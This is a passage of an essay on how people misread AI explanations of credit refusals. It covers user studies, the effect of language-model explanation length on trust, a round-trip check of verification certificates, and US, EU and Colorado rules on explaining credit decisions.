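(The approximate figures are estimates from the paper's regression results.) On three of the four explanations, people did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. They apparently felt that the explanation had given them an answer, although some may have been reluctant to choose "cannot infer" in a quiz. People who scored well on understanding the stated information were not significantly better at recognising what was missing.

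People's confidence was also not a useful warning of wrong inferences. When questions concerned information the explanation stated, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who didn't. But with the importance chart and the model itself, people who wrongly gave a definite answer about unstated information were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. There was no significant difference for the other two explanations.

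### Are the easiest explanations the most misleading?

In a study by Xuan and colleagues, participants rated the map and the importance chart as the easiest to understand and learned the most from them, but seldom recognised their limits. The counterfactual was harder to understand but misled fewer people. The researchers suggest that people who see a feature affect a prediction assume it is the most important one.

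The evidence for a general rule is weaker than this suggests. Participants found the model hardest, yet most of them misread it too, and they recognised its limits about as rarely as those of the map and the chart. Only the counterfactual clearly differs from the other three. Its advantage over the map is the most convincing comparison, because both tests asked about the importance of the two features shown.

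Confusion could also explain some of that advantage. A person who doesn't understand an explanation may choose "cannot infer", which is always right for unstated information. Judging from the reported averages, participants chose it for roughly one in five questions about stated information, where it was always wrong. Less confident people chose it only slightly more often than average, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

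The safer conclusion is that an explanation can be easy to understand and still mislead most of its readers about what it covers. A company that tested its letters only by asking customers to restate them would miss this problem.

### Pairing one explanation with another

The 2025 proposal for complementary explanations tries to prevent such misreadings by adding a second explanation. Xuan and colleagues start by listing what the first one states and which missing information people are likely to invent. They then choose a companion that adds something new, possibly at a different level of detail, without repeating much. The two must also have enough in common for a reader to connect them. Here is how they judge three possible companions for a counterfactual:

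| Companion | Judgment |
|---|---|
| scores for each feature's contribution to the same prediction | good: one explains what produced the result, the other what would change it |
| decision rules | too repetitive: both concern the feature values that determine the output |
| overall importance of each feature | too disconnected: one concerns a single person, the other the whole model |

To limit repetition, they define the information gained from adding explanation Y to explanation X as

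*IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y),*

where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y and I(X; Y) is the amount that the two share. The overlap should be small but not zero. The formula expresses the aim clearly, but the paper doesn't give an exact way to measure either quantity. It suggests rough guides such as length and the number of features, so a designer still has to judge.

Redundancy here means overlap between two explanations, which differs from formal redundancy. Suppose the lender adds a second sentence to the letter: "If you had no missed payments and low debt, and everything else stayed the same, we would approve you." This sentence names the same two features as the first, but it also tells the applicant what would lead to approval, which the first did not. A designer who followed the table might still reject it as a rule paired with a counterfactual.

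### When more explanations don't help

*Explanation Navigator* begins with interviews of nine people without machine learning training about an applicant called Alex, who scored 31 and needed 50 for a higher credit limit. The participants saw three explanations one at a time: a chart of each feature's contribution, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied. The interviewers asked which features had mattered most, whether a feature had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if it increased, and how Alex could reach 50. No single explanation could answer all four questions.

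When an explanation didn't contain the answer, participants usually inferred one anyway. Seven of the nine assumed the features in the counterfactual were the most important. All nine judged importance from the shape or steepness of the curves. Four thought the contribution chart showed how increasing a feature would affect the score.

Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes. Participants tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One had judged importance from the curves, found that the contribution chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves showed importance. A chatbot that answered questions by supplying the right explanation often failed too, because it never explained why people's original reading was wrong. These results are a reason for caution about complementary explanations, although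 there were few interviews and they tested different explanations from the recommended pairs.

### Correcting the conclusion as well

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that addresses the mistaken conclusion first. It works in four steps:

1. Identify what the user wants to know.
2. Check whether the explanation on the screen can answer it.
3. If not, tell the user why not.
4. Show an explanation that can answer it.

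If someone looking at a curve asks which feature mattered most, the chatbot replies that the curve can't be used to rank features because it shows the effect of changing one feature at a time. It then shows the contribution chart. A language model interprets the question, and ordinary programs calculate the charts.

The researchers tested this with 316 people, most of whom reported limited knowledge of AI. Each person saw either contribution charts or curves for two credit applicants. One group got only the explanation and a brief note about what it showed. A second used a chatbot that stopped after step 3, and a third used the full version. Then, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

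| Explanation and type of question | Explanation only | Chatbot explains limits | Chatbot also shows another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| contribution chart, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| contribution chart, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| curve, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Pointing out the limits helped, and supplying the missing information helped further. People who used the full chatbot also did 13.4 percentage points better on answerable questions about the curves than people who had only the explanation. This matters because a group that had merely learned to say "cannot tell" more often would have done worse on those questions. (The paper's overall scores for the contribution chart don't quite match its separate scores, but the improvement is about the same either way.)

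The study took 10.1 minutes on average without a chatbot, 15.7 with the limited one and 16.2 with the full one. The second explanation added only half a minute while raising scores on the unanswerable questions by 16 to 26 points. People who used the full chatbot still got more than a third of those questions wrong. The chatbot itself chose the right tool for only 83 of 100 sampled questions.

Some of the improvement probably came from practice. Participants with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions, and were instructed to find out what they could and couldn't learn from the explanation. Some of the suggested questions closely resembled those on the test. A borrower who has just been refused a loan may not ask anything, especially if the letter seems clear. A fairer comparison would give another group the same warnings as ordinary text, the same extra charts, and the same time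 to study them. Participants also took the test immediately afterwards, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts.

Conversation alone seems to help much less. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge loan applications, first alone and then with AI advice. Some got the advice without explanations, some could explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, and some could do so through a chatbot. The abstract reports better understanding with the chatbot than with the dashboard, but the difference was not significant in the researchers' own test. Participants took an average of 22 minutes without explanations, 34 with the dashboard and between 45 and 62 with the various chatbots.

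Explanations also made people more likely to abandon correct answers. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, people without explanations kept their answer 57% of the time on average. This fell to 29% with the dashboard and 23% with the basic chatbot. He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, though the study didn't measure this directly. The result is still a reason to check how people act after a conversation as well as what they learn from it.

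### Would minimal sufficient reasons mislead people too?

There seems to be no experiment on what people wrongly infer from minimal sufficient reasons, so the answer has to come from argument. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) notes that the guarantee behind these reasons covers anyone who shares the listed features. This is an advantage, because a reader can safely generalise from the refused borrower to every applicant with missed payments and high debt. The interviewees who assumed that Alex's curves applied to other people had no such guarantee.

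Readers may mistake a guarantee that conditions are sufficient for a guarantee that they are necessary. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines x as sufficient for y if x implies y, and as necessary for y if y implies x. The letter shows that the two conditions are sufficient for refusal. An applicant who expects approval after paying off the debt has falsely assumed that high debt was necessary for refusal. A proof that the letter is sound doesn't prevent this mistake, because the applicant adds the false assumption.

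People may also treat the listed features as the most important ones, as most of the interviewees did with the counterfactual. A minimal reason also lists only a few features, so it looks much the same to a lay reader. It is often only one of many minimal reasons the lender could have chosen.

The closest experiment, in *Beyond Attribution* (2024), tested whether explanations stated as sufficient conditions helped people predict an image recogniser's behaviour. They helped somewhat more than importance scores did, by 8.1% on precision and 3.0% on coverage. But the conditions came from a heuristic method, and the experiment measured how well people applied them, not what else people concluded from them.

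Since a full list of alternatives could overwhelm readers, *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) argues that an explanation should address whatever puzzled the person who asked. For the refused borrower, one extra sentence might be enough: "Paying off the debt alone would not change the decision." A formal reasoner could prove that sentence, as it proved the original letter. But the deletion procedure would never produce it, because the procedure only removes conditions from a description of the applicant as they are now. Someone first has to learn, by asking borrowers, which mistake they are likely to make.

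## Explanations written by language models: length and confidence

A lender could also ask a language model to explain the refusal. It might write: "After a careful review of your application, we identified several factors relevant to our decision. Payment history is an important indicator of reliability, and your recent record includes two missed payments. Your current level of debt is also a concern. Taken together, these factors meant that we could not approve your application." This explanation has 52 words, while the two-condition letter has 18. Both name the same two features, but the language model's version omits the guarantee.

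Free text has no list of conditions for a program to delete, so a model can lengthen it without adding information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tested chatbots on requests where a short answer was enough, and many still added context, qualifiers or restatements. Newer models were not consistently briefer. One likely cause is that models learn from ratings that favor thorough-looking answers. This fits the weak preference for longer rules in some of the rule-list experiments.

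The text also might not describe how the model reached its answer. Many current models write intermediate text, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace often improves the answer, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which it did not reflect what had produced the answer. Users often don't see the trace and may instead get a summary written by a smaller model, or just a label such as "planning".

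### Longer text and higher confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025) measured how the length of an explanation affects people's belief in the answer. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions on which the models were right 50% to 63% of the time. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the exam answers, so they had to rely largely on the model's text.

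For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied both the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded ("I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure"). These were the median lengths in words:

| Model and questions | Long | Short | Answer and certainty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 95 | 24 | 9 |

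People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones (Bayes factor 25), and more confident with short explanations than with none (Bayes factor above 100). A Bayes factor of 25 means the results are 25 times as likely if length affects confidence as if it doesn't.

The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure was how often a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the certainty phrase, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about errors that was missing from the explanations.

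But the long explanations added some substance as well as filler. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, one long version defined velocity and gave a reason for rejecting two of the other options. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of filler from the effect of further arguments.

The certainty phrases, which the researchers had assigned without regard to whether the answer was right, strongly affected readers' confidence at every explanation length. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, readers' judgments were more accurate. Readers gained more from a few accurate words about certainty than from a longer explanation.

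### One reason or three

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether shorter explanations persuade people less. In their preregistered experiment, 752 participants acted as hiring managers. They saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience, made a decision, read a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and then decided again.

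In the second half, participants also saw a rating for personality, which counted more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. Participants could use it to do better than the AI, so they had a good reason to overrule the AI.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with AI, same information | Agreed with AI, person knew more | Accuracy gained from the extra rating |
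|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| one reason | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| three reasons | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Both kinds of reasoning made people agree with the AI more when they should have relied on their own knowledge, and significantly reduced what they gained from the AI. The number of reasons made no detectable difference to agreement, so cutting the explanation to a single reason did not detectably reduce this overreliance.

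Cutting an explanation to a single reason could remove information that ought to make a reader doubt that reason. In one example, the AI rejected a candidate with little education and middling experience. The only reason in the short version was that the company had turned down someone with much better education and the same experience. The longer version added that the company had hired people with that better education and even less experience.

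The texts were also tidier than real reasoning traces. The researchers had a model condense the original trace, and for the longer version they asked for three reasons supporting the decision, so any doubts in the trace could have disappeared. The results therefore apply best to one-sided summaries, although these are close to what many products display.

A study of route recommendations also suggests that having some explanation matters more than having a long one. *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2025) compared explanations of 50, 100, 300 and 1,000 Japanese characters. Acceptance stopped rising at about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words, and trust ratings did not change with length. This may be compatible with Steyvers and colleagues' findings, because their short explanations, at 24 to 34 words, were below that level.

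### When more text helped

Some results favour longer text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* gave high school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Each person saw one kind of explanation throughout:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
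| nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The paper calls reasoning traces "persuasive but not informative", though its own figures are more favorable. People shown the full trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people shown only the answer, and they accepted more of the right ones. However, each group had only 25 people, so the four-point advantage of the full trace over the summary could easily be due to chance. People shown arguments on both sides were as accurate overall as those shown the full trace, and they accepted fewer wrong answers.

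Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found an advantage for medium-length explanations. They asked 24 people to judge AI answers to 15 reasoning questions, each accompanied by an explanation of 42 to 150 words. When the AI was wrong, people's estimated chance of noticing was 54% with medium-length explanations, 25% with short ones and 31% with long ones. Only seven answers were wrong, which leaves two or three per length on average, so one unusually easy question could have produced much of that difference.

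Layout may matter as well. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in reasoning and asked 50 people to find them. People found 95.5% of the errors in plain step-by-step text, but only 57.1% in a format that stated a plan before carrying it out. Still, the planned format was the most popular of the six, with 26% of the votes. The formats also differed in length and wording, so the gap can't be attributed to layout alone.

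Records of real conversations suggest that word count is a poor measure of how hard a text is. In tutoring chats, *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in the AI's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding, though students with harder problems may have received longer replies. In conversations about finance, *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found that longer replies were associated with more requests for clarification when they were dense with information or when their wording was easy to read, but with fewer requests when the wording was difficult.

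### Turning a certificate into English and back

None of these studies used a program to check the explanation against what it was supposed to describe. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a system built at J.P. Morgan that makes this check for one kind of text.

Formal verification uses logic to establish whether a system can behave in a certain way. It produces a certificate, a record that another program can check. For example, a bank might ask whether a payment could be settled without sanctions screening. If it could, the certificate would list the steps of such a route. Some researchers have shown proofs directly to readers, but this system turns certificates into ordinary sentences for auditors and compliance officers. It works as follows:

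1. A small neural network writes an explanation of the certificate and copies the names of steps, such as "SanctionsScreening", straight from it.
2. Another network sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the certificate.
3. A conventional program compares the facts in the rebuilt certificate with those in the original.
4. For the kinds of certificate that need more explanatory wording, the system repeats this with 37 settings and keeps the version that preserves the most facts. For the others, it uses the setting that worked best in earlier trials.

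If F(C) is the set of facts in the original certificate and F(C′) the set in the rebuilt one, then

*soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|*

*completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|.*

Suppose the original certificate has ten facts and the rebuilt one has eight of them and nothing else. Soundness is 100% and completeness is 80%. The explanation passes because the check requires perfect soundness but not perfect completeness. It would fail if the rebuilt certificate contained a single wrong fact.

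Rodriguez and colleagues call completeness an "editorial quality" that depends on the certificate and the audience. Listing every step of a ten-step route may make an explanation less clear, but leaving out one item from a set that a proof depends on may undermine the proof. The network learned how much to include from examples based on 48 templates written by experts in the field.

### How often the text was wrong

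Of 420 test explanations, 378 (90.0%) passed. With the best single setting, 61.7% passed, so most of the system's advantage came from trying several versions. On sentence patterns absent from its training data, 82.4% passed. The researchers also tested pairs of large language models, with one writing the explanation and the other rebuilding the certificate. The best pair reached 76.1%, but it had only one attempt at each certificate.

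Of the 42 failures, 20 gave a real step the wrong role, 14 omitted steps and 8 misdescribed what the certificate established. Most contained only one wrong fact. The 14 omissions show that soundness and completeness are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because omitting steps led the second network to reconstruct something false.

Rodriguez and colleagues describe soundness as a hard constraint, but the system does not always satisfy it. The check can still identify suspect text. Because the original certificate is available, a bank could replace any explanation that fails the check with a fixed template.

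The checker wrongly rejected 3.6% of the reference explanations, so the researchers regard 90.0% as a lower bound on the true rate. That follows only if the checker never accepts a false explanation. The two networks were trained together, and the researchers concede that the second may have learned to accept flawed explanations from the first. For some certificates, the system also picks the version that the second network interprets most accurately, then uses the same network to grade it.

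### What the check does not cover

The researchers did not formally test the explanations on people, but the staff responsible for the workflows said the texts were understandable and suitable for compliance reports. The explanations scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity to the experts' templates. Explanations that failed the check still scored 0.88, so a false text can look much like an expert's.

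A pass means that the certificate's facts were preserved when it was translated into English and back. It doesn't establish that the formal description matches what the bank does, or that the bank asked the right question. It also doesn't limit length, because a phrase such as "after a careful review" adds no fact to the rebuilt certificate. Padded text could therefore pass, although this system's templates leave little room for padding.

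This kind of check also can't show what a reader will conclude. The two-condition letter should pass, but borrowers could still misread it. A direct test would replace the second network with a person, who would read the explanation and answer questions about the certificate, including some the explanation leaves open.

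## Credit and data-protection law: how much an affected person must be told

The law limits a lender's choice of explanation. In the United States, a lender must give a refused applicant the main reasons. In the European Union, people can ask how an automated decision used their data. The two rules set different limits, but neither requires disclosure of the whole model or relies on the formal test of sufficiency.

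### Four reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons that is "specific" and indicates the "principal reason(s)". Telling an applicant that they failed to reach the qualifying score, as in "You scored 20 and needed 60", is not enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, says in its official commentary (*Comment for 1002.9*) that giving more than four reasons "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant". This is advice rather than a limit, and the commentary offers no evidence for choosing four.

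The commentary is stricter about accuracy than about length. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as "age of automobile". But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". That is a large concession, because many readers of correct heatmaps saw which part of a curve mattered and still couldn't work out the rule.

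To find the principal reasons, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each feature with the average for people who only just passed. Here is that comparison for the applicant who scored 20, with invented averages that add up to 62:

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Debt | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Savings | 2 | 6 | 4 |
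| Housing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Size of loan | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Income | 10 | 9 | none |
| Time in current job | 6 | 4 | none |

A list of four reasons would include missed payments, debt, savings and housing. A formal method would omit the last two because the first two already guarantee refusal. The commentary's method keeps them because it measures where the applicant fell short, whether or not that was needed for the refusal.

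The two methods can also conflict more seriously. Missed payments, low savings and a middling income form another minimal sufficient reason for this refusal. That set includes income, even though the applicant did slightly better on it than people who passed, and omits debt, the second-largest shortfall. A lender that listed only these reasons in its letter would probably break the rule against leaving out a principal reason, although the letter would be sound and contain nothing redundant.

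### Complex models and withdrawn guidance

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) gives no exemption to lenders whose models are too complicated for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. Lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand their own model is no defence. A note adds that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the approximation. A formal explanation has an advantage here because its guarantee comes from the model itself, but the guarantee doesn't show that the listed features were the principal ones.

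A second circular, first released in September 2023, dealt with vague reasons (CFPB, 2024). If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too broad, and the lender might have to name the type of shop.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. The agency said that it now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it is cutting back enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". In the notice, the agency complains that much of its guidance went beyond the statutes, but it makes no specific objection to either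 circular. A summary by NCLC, a consumer group, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), goes slightly too far in saying that the notice does not question the content of any of the documents.

The withdrawal did not change the regulation, which still requires lenders to give specific principal reasons and has no exception for complex models. The 2022 conclusion therefore remains a natural reading of it. But the regulator no longer states that conclusion explicitly, and lenders are probably under somewhat less pressure to comply.

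Two sets of amendments followed in 2026, and neither changed what a refused applicant must receive. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in April, removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending rule could count as discrimination because of its results. It also changed the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes. Two organisations sued over these changes on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The second rule, summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, dropped "denial-reason data" from the information on small-business credit that lenders must collect and report to the regulator. It did not affect letters to applicants.

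Colorado, by contrast, will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct errors from 1 January 2027, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules that add loan servicing and debt collection to its definition of financial services. A complete list of data helps someone find a mistake in their record, but it wouldn't by itself show which of fifty accurate entries had led to the refusal.

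### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in the court papers as CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although CK's credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

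The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that an Austrian court decided Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK this information. When CK tried to enforce that decision, another court in Vienna had to decide what the company must tell her. According to the banking-law centre CDBF, the second court considered that she should get at least the data, the mathematical formula behind the score and the specific values the company had assigned to her.

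The Vienna court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which set a different standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. The company must tell the person, in terms they can follow, what personal data it used and how its method turned that data into a result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

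The court based its reasoning on the purpose of the right. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A formula can be sound and complete and still be useless for that purpose. The court therefore treated intelligibility as part of the duty to explain, whereas much of the technical literature treats it as an expected result of brevity.

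The judgment also suggests that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Austrian court could find it enough to explain how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is only one possibility, and the decision in her case is left to the Austrian court. Lay users often misread this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, too.

A company can't avoid the duty just by calling its method a trade secret. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), it must give the disputed information to a data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. A judge may therefore get a fuller account than the customer does. That is sensible, provided someone checks that the customer's shorter account is true.

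Even a true and understandable explanation may not show whether the decision was right. SmarterArticles describes 2026 work by three researchers in Germany, who argue that the most popular explanation methods cannot show this. Formal methods have the same limit.

### Two readers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between deployers, the organisations (such as banks) that use an AI system, and the people its decisions affect. The Act classifies most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions containing "concise, complete, correct and clear" information. "Correct" corresponds to soundness, but the article doesn't specify how to be both concise and complete. These requirements suit a professional reader, since the instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and human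 oversight.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a borrower who is significantly harmed by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR may cover fully automated refusals and leave Article 86 to cases where an employee made the final decision. Explaining the "main elements" is closer to giving the principal reasons that American law requires than to giving a full account. But the deployer must also explain the system's role, which a list of features can't do.

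Under the 2024 text of the Act, Articles 13 and 86 were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. It did not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but the right in that article depends on the high-risk classification, which the Commission did propose to postpone. A borrower who wants to rely on the Act in late 2026 therefore has to check the outcome of the proposal.

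### One refusal under each rule

*What follows is analysis of an invented case, not a statement of the law.* Suppose that the lender learned its points from past loans with a program that counts as AI, that it refuses applications automatically, and that every rule in the table applies. It could send the applicant one of these:

- the score sheet, with all seven features, the points and the pass mark
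- four names: "missed payments, debt, savings, housing"
- the minimal reason: the two-condition letter, which guarantees refusal for anyone with two missed payments and high debt

| Rule | Score sheet | Four names | Minimal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | doubtful unless it marks the principal reasons | probably enough | probably enough |
| GDPR after C-203/22 | probably enough with a plain introduction | probably not enough | doubtful |
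| AI Act, Article 86 | needs the system's role and the main elements | needs the system's role and perhaps more detail | needs the system's role |
| Colorado from 2027 | closest to the requirement | not enough | not enough |

Under Regulation B, the score sheet contains too much. It includes income and time in the job, where the applicant did better than people who passed, and leaves the reader to work out which entries mattered most. The minimal reason does well, but partly by luck, because it contains the two largest shortfalls and the other minimal reason does not. A lender that wanted to use formal explanations in the United States would have to choose among them by importance and add any principal reason that the chosen one left out.

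The results under the GDPR are almost reversed. The four names don't tell the applicant how the lender used the data. The minimal reason explains how the lender used two features but doesn't disclose that the lender considered five others. The score sheet covers all seven features, and adding up seven numbers is hardly the kind of complex formula the court had in mind. If the lender used a hundred decision trees instead, sending them all would presumably fail to meet the requirement.

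A short addition could make the minimal reason adequate under European law: "We also considered your income, savings, time in your job, housing and the size of the loan. With no missed payments you would have scored 50, with low debt 45, and with both 75. You needed 60." These sentences are all redundant in the formal sense, but they identify all the data used and show what a change would have done. They also show a borrower who plans to pay off the debt and apply again that this alone would not be enough.

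The minimal reason lets an applicant who wants to challenge the refusal concentrate on whether the missed payments and the debt are recorded correctly. Its guarantee holds whatever the other features are, so a mistake in the record of the applicant's savings can't have changed this decision. Correcting the missed payments or the debt might still not reverse the refusal, and a mistake about savings could matter next time, which is a good argument for letting people see the rest of the data on request.

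### Could a duty to explain everything harm consumers?

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, question the assumption that more explanation is always better for the public. Their game-theoretic model includes a policy-maker who wants to maximise social welfare, two competing firms that want to maximise profit, and consumers who differ from one another. In this model, regulation may be redundant, and compulsory full transparency can leave both firms and consumers worse off.

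A simple example, not taken from their model, shows how this could happen. One lender gives brief explanations and charges slightly less than a rival that explains everything. Borrowers who don't care about explanations choose the first lender. If the law requires both lenders to explain everything, and doing so is expensive, those borrowers pay for explanations they don't want.

The main reply is that a refused applicant is not much like a customer choosing between two products. CK did not choose Dun & Bradstreet, which was assessing her for another company, and she could not have switched to a credit agency that gave better explanations. Dun & Bradstreet did not voluntarily give her an adequate explanation, despite years of litigation. In this one case, at least, regulation was not redundant.

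Explanations can also benefit people who never read them. The CFPB's 2022 circular quotes court decisions that say lenders will be discouraged from discriminating if they know they must explain their decisions. It adds that Congress expected the notices to improve competition in lending. These expectations don't show that the notices have either effect, but a welfare calculation that omitted these benefits would be biased against regulation.

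The two positions conflict less than the paper's title implies, because its warning concerns compulsory *full* transparency. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and the Court of Justice rejected the formula and the step-by-step account as ways of informing CK. Of these rules, Colorado's comes closest to full transparency, but even it requires banks to show the customer's data rather than how the model works.
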